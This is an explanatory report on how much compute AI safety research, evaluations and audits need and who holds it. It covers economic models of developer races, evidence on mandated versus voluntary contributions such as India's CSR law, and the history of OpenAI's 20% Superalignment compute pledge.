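# Mandated and Voluntary Compute for AI Safety Research and Audits

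## What safety research and audits need compute for, and who has it

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence systems could cause harm and how to prevent it. Much of it consists of experiments on AI models, which need computing power, or compute. Evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do, also need it, as do audits, in which someone independent of a developer checks its safety claims and practices against a stated standard. Most of the compute belongs to the companies whose models are being studied, or to the firms that rent chips to them.

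Safety compute is compute used for safety research, evaluations or audits, whether by a company's own staff or by outsiders. Capability research aims to make models more able, and a frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. To give outsiders more compute, a government could compel companies to provide it or pay for it, companies could offer it voluntarily, or researchers could buy it with grants or public money. No general levy on compute for AI safety appears to be in force anywhere, so the compulsory options exist mainly as proposals, with precedents from other industries.

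### Compute and its units

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) describes compute as one of three technical inputs to AI, alongside data and algorithms, with human skill necessary for all three. People measure compute in operations, chip-hours or money. An operation (a floating-point operation, or FLOP) is one step of arithmetic, and the total shows how much computation went into a model. A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour, the natural unit for renting. Budgets and company accounts record compute in money, though the amount of arithmetic a dollar buys changes with every generation of chips.

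A bare count of chips can mislead for the same reason. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025), which draws partly on a survey of researchers, found no consistent relation between the number of GPUs (graphics processing units, the most common AI chips) at an institution and the number of papers it produced. It found a clearer relation between total arithmetic speed and the number of papers, especially in industry. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, therefore converts each fleet of chips into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (a widely used data-centre chip) that would have the same capacity. The conversion is based on peak speed, so it measures what a fleet could do, not how much it is used.

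Training and inference use compute differently. Training passes large amounts of data through a model and adjusts its weights, the billions of internal numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference is running the finished model to get an answer. A single answer takes very little compute, but the total adds up for a popular model, which produces answers all day for years.

Company accounts instead separate compute for serving customers from compute for research and training. Tom's Hardware, in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, examined the share-sale prospectus of Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. About $2.4 billion of that, or 27% at most, went to serving customers, and by the outlet's estimate at least $5.9 billion, or 66%, went to training, research and internal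 use. The larger category includes some inference, because Anthropic's own staff also run Claude. Neither category isolates safety work. Anthropic treats its compute as one pool for every workload and does not disclose how it decides the split. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's 2025 compute at roughly half research and training and half inference for users.

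### What each kind of work takes

A safety researcher may train a model or inspect an existing one, and training can cost far more. Heim and Anderljung (2022) gave an example of each in *Comments on the interim report of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. Training Google's 2022 language model PaLM cost an estimated $9 million to $23 million in compute, while a published study of anti-Muslim bias in OpenAI's GPT-3 probably needed about $24. The researchers would have sent some 10,000 prompts of about 20 tokens (word fragments) each and received 10,000 answers of the same length, for a total of 400,000 tokens at six cents per thousand. The prices and models are old, but the costs differ by a factor of several hundred thousand, so even large errors in the estimates would not change the comparison.

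Many safety experiments fall between those extremes. A researcher may fine-tune a model, which means training it a little further, to see whether an unwanted behavior survives, or record its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while producing an answer. Both require control over the weights and the chips that run them. Small models need little hardware. *FutureSim* (2026), a forecasting test for AI agents, needed a single A100 or H100 chip to host a model of eight billion parameters that served as a search tool. Staff pay would far exceed a compute bill of $24, even if the staff worked part time. The survey in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* found a median of four contributors, who may not have worked full time, and 123 days per project. It covered projects on large models in general and gave no separate figure for safety.

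Evaluators mostly need large amounts of compute for inference. Models answer differently from one attempt to the next, so one attempt is weak evidence. Newer tests also involve agents, which are models that take many steps on a task and reread a growing record of their work as they go. To price such a test, an evaluator multiplies the tokens each model reads and writes by the price per million tokens, then adds up the results, including those for any models that do the grading. For example, *LongSearchEval* (2026), which tests web search rather than safety, reports a budget of $2,943 for 3.04 billion tokens read and 224 million written, with $1,812 for collecting the answers and $1,131 for grading them.

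Costs at this level add up when tests are repeated. According to *EarlyEval* (2026), one pass through SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, costs several hundred dollars for a frontier model, and a development cycle can involve dozens of passes. The size of the budget also affects the result. The security tests in *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) ran on Inspect, a free testing framework from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's model-testing body. Each run had a dollar limit, so the results show how success rises with spending. In a test of dangerous abilities, an evaluator who stops at a low limit may record a failure where a better-funded attacker would have succeeded.

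The developer also sets the price. In *FutureSim*, a run cost about $50 with DeepSeek V4 Pro and $150 with Qwen3.6 Plus at metered rates. For GPT 5.5 and Opus 4.6, the experimenters bought flat subscriptions at roughly $220 a month each, and guessed that metered use might have cost ten times more. If they are right, a change in subscription terms could make the same experiment too expensive for a small group, even if the chips stayed the same.

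An auditor may need less compute than either, but more access to the developer's models and results. Suppose a developer claims that its new model cannot help anyone build a weapon. To check this, the auditor needs the version the developer tested, preferably before release, and often a variant without the usual refusals and filters, since these can hide what the model can do. The auditor also needs the developer's internal results and some account of how it obtained them. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts such access into levels, from plain queries to full inspection of the model's internals.

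Time is the best-documented resource for this work. AISI and Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, while the longest assessments that Charnock and colleagues describe exceed 20 business days. Extra days let outsiders design tests for the particular model, fix them when they break and run them again. They also take up more of the developer's staff time, because staff must supervise the visitors, set up secure access and answer questions. Charnock and colleagues think that a dedicated liaison and shared standards would ease the load, which is plausible, but somebody at the developer still has to do the work, and donated chips can't replace that labor.

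### Renting chips and getting at models

Anyone with money can rent chips. Chips are physical objects, a job running on one keeps other jobs off it, and a supplier can meter the hours used. Sastry and colleagues call these properties excludability and quantifiability, and list them among the reasons governments find compute easier to govern than data or algorithms.

A trained model is a file that is easy to copy, and a developer that lets a copy out cannot get it back. Frontier developers therefore keep the weights of their closed models on servers they control and let customers query the models through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program use another over a network. Heim and Anderljung predicted in 2022 that research would increasingly depend on such models, because handing out copies would make a model harder to sell and its misuse harder to prevent. To study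 one of these models, a researcher who rents a thousand H100s still needs model access, which is the permission and technical means to query or inspect a developer's model.

Anyone can run an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the weights. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that in October 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by six to seven months in cybersecurity skills. That lag may hardly matter for research on how models work in general, and an open model and rented chips are enough for that work. An open model can't replace a closed one in an audit, because the claim being audited is about that particular closed model.

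Researchers who pay for API queries get both computing time and access to a model, but the developer decides how much access to sell. They normally receive text, without the activations or gradients (the signals that training uses to adjust weights) needed for deeper inspection. To get those, outside researchers must usually work on the developer's servers or through a special interface to them, so even well-funded researchers end up using the developer's compute. Heim and Anderljung proposed that the United States let academics spend public compute budgets on queries to other organisations' models, and that it consider paying developers to open them. They expected private companies to be the hardest to persuade. In a submission to Britain's *Future of compute review*, a group of AI governance specialists made a similar request for more compute for academics, including safety researchers,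 and API access to trained models.

A researcher's own employer can also delay or block access to AI after a provider has granted it. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten programmes that offered AI access to academics in September 2026. In eight or nine of them, depending on which of two AI-assisted readings is used, the public terms did not establish that a winner could start work without further action by the university. The two readings agreed only weakly on this item. Lavinda also describes one request at one university, for a workspace with 25 seats. The university's policy required a review even of free AI tools, and Lavinda had received no substantive reply 18 days after the request. This evidence is limited, but it is reason to distrust any count of safety compute that includes awards without checking whether recipients can use them.

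### The forms a contribution can take

A company can contribute in three ways. It can reserve compute for its own safety staff, which is an internal allocation. It can make an in-kind transfer, giving outsiders compute or model use instead of money, often as compute credits. These credits are prepaid use of a provider's chips or models, usually valued at the provider's own prices. Or it can pay cash, which the recipient uses to buy what it needs on the market. The law can require any of these, and a company can also do any of them voluntarily.

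| Form | Voluntary version | Compelled version | Who does the safety work | Access to closed models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal allocation | A developer reserves compute for its safety teams | Minimum safety share: at least a set percentage of the developer's compute must go to safety work | The developer's staff | Already in hand |
| In-kind transfer | Donated chip-hours, credits or user seats | A duty to supply compute or model use to evaluators, auditors or researchers | Outsiders | Only if the transfer includes model use |
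| Cash | Grants and donations | Cash levy: a compulsory payment set by compute, spending or revenue | Outsiders, who buy compute on the market | Only what the developer agrees to sell |

Several companies can also pay cash into a pooled fund, which is spent by a body that none of them controls. Academics currently encounter in-kind transfers most often. Frontier developers ran six of the ten programmes in Lavinda's sample, and nearly all of those six gave credits or seats. The forms differ most in the last column of the table. A levy could raise a lot of money without helping auditors if developers remained free to refuse them.

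### How much the developers have, and how much everyone else has

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, Epoch AI reported that November. That was more than it spent in the first half of the year and comes to almost $40 billion at an annual rate, up from $433 million in 2023. Epoch AI puts the annual growth in spending at fourfold for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times its 2025 figure.

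Epoch AI's median estimates of compute for December 2025 were 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind and 1.19 million for Anthropic. The margins of error are wide, and Google DeepMind's figure could be anywhere between about 1 million and 2.5 million. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own more than 70% of the world's AI compute.

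Even a developer this large can run short of compute. In the third quarter, customer demand exceeded what Anthropic's chips could deliver, and the company bought $5 billion of short-term capacity at well above its long-term prices, according to the Hindustan Times report *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. In such a quarter, a developer that sets aside chip-hours for safety work must either give up selling them or buy replacements at the higher price.

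Researchers outside the companies have far less compute. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers in which a typical respondent could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. The survey covered academics in AI generally, so safety researchers may be somewhat better or worse off. Public computing facilities help a little. The pilot of the US National AI Research Resource supported about 900 teams and educators in two and a half years.

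Anthropic's 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 outnumber one person's four GPUs in 2024 by about 300,000 to one. That ratio is unfair because it compares a company with a person and uses figures from different years. But if Anthropic's fleet were divided among 10,000 people, a head count chosen only for illustration, each would still have about 120 H100-equivalents, before subtracting the chips that serve customers.

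How much this gap matters depends on the work. One per cent of Anthropic's third-quarter spending would pay for a test on the scale of *LongSearchEval* more than 30,000 times. A contribution that is very small by a developer's standards would therefore end the compute shortage for most evaluators. They would then find it harder to get access to the unreleased model and time with the people who look after it. Auditors are in much the same position. The gap matters most for researchers who need to train large models or repeat a training run under different conditions. Four GPUs are too few for that work, and these researchers could use almost any number of chips.

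## Why developers may supply too little safety compute on their own

A developer pays the full cost of its safety work but receives only part of the benefit. In a hypothetical case, a piece of safety work would cost a developer $100 million and avert $300 million of expected harm (the cost of each possible harm times its probability, added up). The developer would bear a fifth of that harm, say through lawsuits and lost customers, so the work is worth $60 million to it. It declines because it would lose $40 million, even though society as a whole, including the developer, would gain $200 million. A grant of just over $40 million would make the work worthwhile for the developer, as would a liability rule that made it bear more than a third of the harm.

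Nobody knows what fraction of the harm from AI systems falls on their developers, and it surely varies with the type of harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) argues that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. One of its examples is non-consensual intimate imagery, where victims suffer psychological and social harm that the company whose system made the images does not bear.

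Others can also use the results of safety work without paying for them. Economists call something a public good if people can use it freely and one person's use leaves no less for anyone else. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) applies the idea to frontier benchmarks, the shared tests developers use to compare their best models. Regulators, business customers and researchers all benefit from a good test, but its builder captures only a fraction of its value. The test also needs harder questions as models improve, so the cost keeps rising. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes a similar case for exploratory safety research, where the costs come upfront and others can copy what works.

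The public-good argument is weaker for some other uses of safety compute. A filter that a developer builds for its chatbot mostly protects the developer's customers and reputation. A developer can also keep its findings secret, which preserves its advantage but leaves rivals to repeat the work.

### What a race adds

Suppose the safety work in the example also delays a new model, and the developer loses $30 million of profit to a rival. Doing the work would now leave the developer $70 million worse off. Society loses much less from the delay, since customers still get a model and the profit has only moved from one company to another. All the developers might prefer that everyone do the work, but each would still rather not be the only one doing it.

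Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts this into a model. Three developers each choose what share of their compute goes to capability research. Arriving earlier at very advanced AI improves a developer's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of the three wipes out the stakes of all. Each developer counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. It accepts another month of delay only if that month lowers cumulative hazard, the monthly risks of catastrophe added together, by at least

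N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π

Here N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate (the share of value lost by waiting a month), κ measures how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the threshold is about 8.3 percentage points. If the developers chose one common speed, they would accept the delay for 0.25 points.

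That 33-fold gap is less informative than it looks, because Gan chose κ so that the three developers would put half of their compute into capability research, and most of the 8.3 points follows from that choice. The direction of the effect depends less on the calibration. If one developer cuts its capability research almost to zero, its rivals reduce theirs only from 50% to 35% of their compute, and risk falls by about 27% of the amount it would if the same limit applied to every developer.

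### How the price of compute affects safety

In a race like this, making compute cheaper can help or hurt. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, worked out when it does which. Each developer in their model buys compute at a given price and divides it between safety and performance, at the same moment as its rivals. Write x for the compute it spends on safety and y for the compute it spends on performance. Then

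performance: p = B·y^β

safety: s = A·x^α ÷ p^θ

A and B measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work. The exponents α and β measure how fast safety and performance grow with compute, and the exponent θ measures how strongly safety and performance trade off. When θ is above zero, the same amount of safety compute produces less safety in a more capable system.

A developer's chance of winning the race is its share of all developers' total performance. Its safety level, s, is the odds that it causes no disaster, so s = 4 means a four in five chance that it causes none. The winner collects a fixed prize if no disaster happens. If one does, every developer incurs a penalty. Developers pay for their compute in either case. In the basic version of the model, any developer can cause the disaster, while in a variant only the winner can.

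Jensen and colleagues then looked for equilibria, meaning sets of choices from which no developer would gain by departing alone. They couldn't solve the model with a formula, so they computed equilibria for many combinations of parameters. Their claims are patterns that held at every point they tested, which falls short of proof. For two identical developers, the probability of a safe outcome rises with the price of compute if and only if

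θ > α/β

The introduction to their paper states this condition the other way round, but the formal claim and derivation support the version given here.

To see why, let α and β both be one half, so that the threshold for θ is 1, and suppose that cheap chips lead a developer to buy four times as much compute for both performance and safety. The system's performance doubles. The extra safety compute would also double its safety, but a more capable system is harder to control. If θ is 1.5, the doubled performance divides safety by about 2.8, which outweighs the gain from the safety compute. Odds of 4 to 1 against a disaster drop to about 2.8 to 1, and the chance of avoiding one falls from 80% to 74%. If θ is 0.5, the same purchase raises that chance to about 85%.

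Above the threshold, developers in the model do not shift enough compute into safety to make up the difference. A developer with cheap chips could put a larger share of them into safety, but its rivals have cheap chips too, and holding back on performance would make it less likely to win.

It is unclear which side of the threshold the real industry is on. Jensen and colleagues give no estimate of θ, and they note that there is far less research on how safety grows with compute than on how performance does. In favour of cheap compute, they cite a 2022 result from Bai and colleagues, in which helpful and harmless language models improved at similar rates as the models grew. That result covers how chatbots behave in conversation, and it may not carry over to systems that could cause a disaster.

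The price in the model applies to all compute, whatever the developer uses it for. A tax on every chip-hour would therefore raise safety only if θ is above the threshold, and a general discount would do so only if θ is below it. The model does not cover a discount for safety work alone, or compute for outside researchers and auditors, who aren't competing for the prize.

Charging developers different prices for compute changes the results. If one developer gets compute cheaply enough, its rivals can hardly compete, so it can focus on safety, and the probability of a safe outcome approaches 100%. A smaller discount for one developer can lower safety. The result also depends on a prize of fixed size, since a developer that valued more capable AI for its own sake would keep pushing performance after its rivals had dropped out. A government that gave one developer such a large discount would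 also create a near-monopoly, a drawback that the model leaves out.

Smaller discounts give mixed results. Suppose one developer, the stronger one, is better at turning compute into performance. If only the winner can cause a disaster, a discount for the stronger developer is better than the same discount for the weaker one whenever θ is above −1. If any developer can cause a disaster, discounting the stronger developer's compute is the better choice only when θ is high. In the example Jensen and colleagues plot, where the discount halves the price of compute, giving neither developer a discount is best when θ is very high.

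In the model, helping the more cautious developer often fails. It works if only the winner can cause a disaster and the two developers hold very different beliefs about how hard safety is, but it can backfire when their beliefs differ less. If the cautious developer is cautious because it expects a disaster to harm it more, a discount for its reckless rival is often better. The discount puts the reckless developer ahead, so it feels less pressure to cut corners, and the cautious developer would cut few corners anyway.

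### Private reasons to pay for safety

Customers already pay for some safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that rents out a language model to competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. A safer model saves the agency money, so the provider can charge more for it. The provider therefore has a reason to invest in safety even if it faces no liability itself.

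The provider may still invest too little, because it has to bargain over the fee and captures only part of what its customers save. The businesses, however, generally spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profit, because each can take sales from its rivals by having fewer accidents. They spend less when the provider invests more, but the total does not fall. Tsoy covers only everyday failures, such as toxic answers and unqualified advice, and leaves out catastrophic risks.

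Insurers could add to the pressure, since an insurer that pays for accidents gains when fewer happen. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* suggests that compulsory insurance might even finance shared research. If the insurer were a mutual, owned by its policyholders, a law requiring developers to join would in effect make them partners in a joint safety programme.

Courts can raise the fraction in the invented example by holding the developer liable for more of the harm. But a company cannot pay out more than it has, and the worst harms could exceed that. Employees who care about safety can leave for a competitor, taking scarce skills with them. Developers may also hope that good conduct will prevent stricter laws. Gan points out that the White House accord on AI safety controls, which six companies signed in September 2026, mentions possible codification into law. That gives the signatories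 some reason to make the voluntary version look adequate.

Some safety work also improves the product. Its spillover is how much it increases models' capabilities. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, acknowledges that safer designs can reduce performance but gives an example that improves both safety and performance. Models that write out their reasoning before answering perform better, and people can read that reasoning to oversee them. In Jensen and colleagues' model, a θ at or below zero represents such cases. They mention self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they drove well but crashed often.

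If customers would pay an extra $50 million for a safer model, the developer in the first example would gain $110 million from work that costs $100 million, so it would do the work even if no law required it. These private incentives are probably weakest for rare and very large harms, and for findings that mostly help other people.

### Why undersupply does not settle the case for compulsion

A law could make the developer in the example spend the $100 million. If the developer would have spent it anyway, the law adds paperwork but no safety. If the work averts only $80 million of harm, society loses $20 million. The developer might also satisfy the rule with as little effort as possible, perhaps by running easy tests repeatedly. *Beyond disclosure*, a paper on a spending law in India, raises the concern that companies with no motive of their own may comply in form but not in substance.

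A minimum standard can also be too low or too high. In Tsoy's model, which assumes perfect enforcement, requiring the businesses to meet a safety level below what the market already supplies changes nothing. A higher requirement raises investment, but a very strict one can make the businesses give up the AI model, and strict rules on the provider can drive it out of the market.

In a race, developers may also offset part of what a law requires. In Gan's model, a mandate raises every developer's safety share from 5% to 25% of compute. The developers respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6%. It would fall to 4.1% if they also had to observe a common limit on research. The starting figure of 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and is not an estimate of the actual risk. The developers'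 response is also implausibly strong, because shares of 25% and 75% leave no compute for customers. This happens in the model because developers' payoffs include no revenue from services. A company with customers to keep would find it harder to speed up, so the mandate might reduce the risk more than it does in Gan's model.

### Evidence on compulsion and voluntary giving

Economists call it crowding out when people give less voluntarily because the state already makes them contribute. In the simplest theory, donors care only about how much a charity has to spend, so they cut their gifts by one dollar for each dollar of tax that goes to the charity. People who enjoy giving, or want others to see them give, will cut their gifts by less.

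Andreoni (1993), in *An Experimental Test of the Public-Goods Crowding-Out Hypothesis*, tested in the laboratory whether compulsory contributions displace voluntary ones. Players in groups of three decided how many tokens to put into a common project. In one version, a tax first moved some of each player's tokens into the project. Voluntary giving fell by about 70% of the tax, so the total still rose. Sutter and Weck-Hannemann (2004), in *An Experimental Test of the Public Goods Crowding Out Hypothesis*, repeated the experiment and found almost complete displacement when the tax was imposed from outside. A third experiment, *Crowding Out Voluntary Contributions to Public Goods*, used two levels of tax and reshuffled the groups every round. Its results were consistent with complete displacement in two of three comparisons.

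*Government support and charitable donations* (2017), which pools earlier estimates, found that an extra dollar of government support was associated with 64 cents less private giving in experiments but 6 cents more in data from outside the laboratory. The second figure may be too high because an event such as an earthquake can lead both governments and private donors to give more, even if neither influences the other.

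Studies that try to correct for this still disagree. *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?*, an NBER article in which Andreoni reviews his own later work, describes data on more than 8,000 American charities. Private donations fell by about 75% of the value of government grants, and 70% of that fall happened because the charities did less fundraising. In Britain, a study of more than 5,000 applications for lottery money compared charities that won grants with charities that had similar scores but did not. The grants increased the winners' total income and seemed to attract other money. The American result suggests that an evaluator with public funding might stop asking developers for compute credits, even if the developers were still willing to give them.

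These studies mostly concern governments that give money to charities. India offers a closer parallel to a minimum safety share. Under a law that took effect in 2014, companies above certain size or profit thresholds must spend at least 2% of their average profit over three years on corporate social responsibility (CSR), such as education, health or environmental projects, or explain why they have not. *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility* (Dharmapala and Khanna, 2016) examined the 100 largest companies. Those that had been spending less than 2% spent more after the law, while those that had been spending more cut back towards 2%. The increases were larger than the cuts, so total spending rose. The paper also compared the share prices of companies just above and just below the profit threshold when the government announced the plan in 2010. Affected companies lost about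 2.6% to 3.3% of their value, which suggests that the spending would bring them little in return.

*How a Mandate Shrunk India Inc's Voluntary Philanthropy* (Tantri, 2023) covers a broader set of companies for five years before and five years after the law. Companies that had spent less than 2% of profits on CSR raised their spending from 0.7% to 2.2%, while those that had spent more cut theirs from 10.8% to 3.6%. High spenders that the law did not cover also cut back sharply, so only part of that fall looks like crowding out. Measured against them, the decline was about 30% of earlier spending. Total CSR spending rose by 82%, though some of that increase might have happened without the law.

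Columbia Business School's *What Happens When CSR Is Mandated?* (2022), a brief on the same research, claims that the law reduced total spending. But the 33% decline it cites covers only the former high spenders, so Tantri's total is more credible. Compliance was also uneven. *Incentives for corporate social responsibility in India* (Bansal, Khanna and Sydlowski, 2021) studied 39,736 companies and found that those under the law spent an average of 1% of profits in its first years, half the target. Companies were also less influenced by each other's example once the law had set a norm.

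The high spenders probably cut back because their giving no longer set them apart. *Does a Government Mandate Crowd Out Voluntary Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Rajgopal and Tantri, 2023), the full study behind Tantri's article, found that these firms spent more on advertising after the law, as if to replace a lost signal. A developer that advertises its safety work might also cut back under a mandate, but it would have less reason to cut work it needs to sell its models or avoid lawsuits.

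India's law raised the total because it brought in many companies that had been giving little. Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, so one generous company could determine whether the total rises or falls. Suppose, again with invented figures, that two developers have equal amounts of compute and use 1% and 8% of it for safety. A law then sets a minimum of 3%. If the first developer rises to the minimum and the second cuts its share by 30%, as India's high spenders did relative to companies outside the law, the sum of their shares falls from 9% to 8.6%. If the second drops to the minimum, the sum falls to 6%.

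## What voluntary pledges and donations have delivered

A law can displace voluntary safety compute only if companies already provide some, and it is hard to establish how much they provide. Most of the public record consists of announcements. To judge an announcement, a reader needs to know how much compute the company will give, what total any percentage refers to, the deadline, who will receive the compute, and who can check that it was delivered. OpenAI specified only some of these in its 2023 pledge, which is probably the best known.

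### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment (the work of making AI systems follow human intent), led the team. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this problem.

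OpenAI's pledge had a purpose, a percentage and an end date in July 2027. But the announcement did not include the amount of compute OpenAI had secured, so outsiders could not convert the percentage into chip-hours. It was also unclear whether "secured" covered only the chips OpenAI was already using or also the capacity it had ordered for later years.

A person familiar with the team's work told Fortune that OpenAI never explained how to calculate the 20%, so even the team did not know the schedule (Kahn 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the compute in the fourth.

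The amount of compute OpenAI pledged to alignment research depends on how the 20% is read. Suppose the compute it could use in a year, as of July 2023, was 100 units. On the most generous reading, it pledged 20 units a year for four years, or 80 in total. If the 20% was a total to spread over four years, it pledged 20 units.

On either reading, OpenAI had promised a share of only the compute it had in July 2023, and its total compute then grew very quickly. The table below assumes that total compute tripled each year, which is roughly Epoch AI's estimate of the growth in OpenAI's compute spending. The unit figures are invented.

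| Year, from July | All OpenAI compute (units) | Share owed at 20 units a year | Share owed at 5 units a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023–24 | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| 2024–25 | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| 2025–26 | 900 | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| 2026–27 | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| All four years | 4,000 | 2% | 0.5% |

Someone who took the pledge to mean a fifth of all OpenAI's computing would have expected 800 units over the four years, ten times what OpenAI owed on the generous reading and 40 times what it owed on the other. Because a dollar buys more arithmetic each year, the shares would fall even faster if the table counted operations instead of spending. The growth also shows no sign of stopping. *Letter to OpenAI from Senator Warren* put the company's later spending commitments at roughly $1.4 trillion over eight years.

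A company can have a legitimate reason to pledge a share of a fixed base, because it can budget for a fixed amount. It could not estimate the cost of pledging a fifth of all its future compute. A fixed amount is also easier to check if it is published, but OpenAI did not publish the amount it pledged.

### What the Superalignment team received

Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to the promised 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Researchers could ask for extra compute, known as "flex" compute, between OpenAI's quarterly budget reviews, but managers routinely turned down the team's requests. The team published a study in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one of the sources said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

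Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people and moved the remaining members to other work. Leike wrote publicly that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

Six anonymous sources agreed on the main point, and Leike's public statement fits their account, though they may have had grievances after watching their team collapse. Five said that access to compute got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted as a board member to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. But another said the team had been short of compute from the start. Kahn's sources also said that Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments over its compute allocation. If so, the pledge depended largely on one executive's standing in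 the company.

In 2026, Tech Brew gave a more precise figure. Summarising a New Yorker investigation, it reported that the team got around 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on the company's oldest hardware. The account is secondhand, and it is unclear which total the percentage refers to. If it refers to the first year in the table, the team received one or two units. Spreading the compute evenly would have given it five that year, even under the weaker reading. One or two units would match the third schedule that Kahn's source described, in which nearly all the compute comes in the last year. The age of the hardware would also make the team's share less valuable.

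### OpenAI's reply

Five U.S. senators, in their *Letter to OpenAI* (2024), asked the company that July whether it still planned to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to safety research and, if not, what the actual percentage was. OpenAI had pledged 20% of a fixed amount of compute, so their question described a much larger commitment.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied nine days later. According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Dedicated to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024), he wrote that the company would keep its promise to allocate 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years. OpenAI's letter referred to the resources it "had secured" by July 2023 and added that the commitment had always covered safety efforts across the company. Altman then posted that OpenAI was committed to allocating "at least 20% of the computing resources"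 to safety across the entire company. His post, which appears in NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers* (2024), did not specify the total to which the 20% applied.

OpenAI's reply is partly right. In the 2023 announcement, it called the Superalignment team its main bet but expected many teams to contribute, so compute used elsewhere in the company could count. But the announcement was about aligning superintelligence, which is narrower than AI safety in general. It also said the new team's work would add to what OpenAI was already doing to make ChatGPT and other current models safer. If that existing work counts towards the 20%, OpenAI could meet much of its pledge with filters and tests it needs anyway to sell its products.

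OpenAI's answer to the senators about the pledge gave no figure for the compute it had used so far. There is fairly good evidence that one team received much less than it expected, but hardly any about the company's total. OpenAI has until July 2027 to deliver, so it could still keep the literal promise with a large allocation in the final year. After several years of growth, 20% of its 2023 compute would be a small part of its budget.

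### Money and credits for outsiders

Companies have also given resources to outside researchers. In October 2023, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members at the time were Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, launched an AI Safety Fund. OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023), a joint announcement by the four companies, put the initial commitment at over $10 million. That total included money from the philanthropists Jaan Tallinn and Eric Schmidt and from the Packard and McGovern foundations, although according to a footnote the Packard money was not yet formally committed. The companies did not publish how much each donor was giving, so the total is only an upper limit on what they contributed themselves.

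The fund was meant for academics, research institutes and startups anywhere in the world. Its main purpose was to develop new evaluations and methods of red teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses). The Meridian Institute, a separate organisation, would run it with an advisory committee that included independent experts and people from AI companies. This made it similar to a pooled fund, though the donors kept some influence through the committee.

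At the prices in *LongSearchEval*, $10 million would pay for about 3,400 tests of that size. It would make little difference to someone who needs to train large models, and it is about 0.1% of what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026. Recipients could choose what to buy, an advantage over credits. But the companies did not promise access to closed models, so a grant holder who needed an unreleased model still had to ask its developer.

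A grant is easy to trace because it has a recipient, a date and an amount. A researcher who never receives the money can also complain without risking a job at the company that promised it. However, the figure announced at launch is what donors committed, and researchers may receive a different amount.

Developers also run programmes that give researchers credits or user seats. The total value of these awards is hard to calculate, partly because of the university approvals that Lavinda describes. A developer can announce an award and count it at full price while the recipient waits for permission to use it, and credits that nobody redeems cost the developer almost nothing.

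The dollar value of donated compute is also uncertain. A developer that gave away one of the $220 monthly subscriptions used for *FutureSim* could report a gift of $220 a month, or $2,200 at metered rates if the experimenters' estimate is right. The gift could cost the developer less than either figure if its chips would otherwise sit idle. The cost would be higher during a shortage like Anthropic's in the third quarter of 2026.

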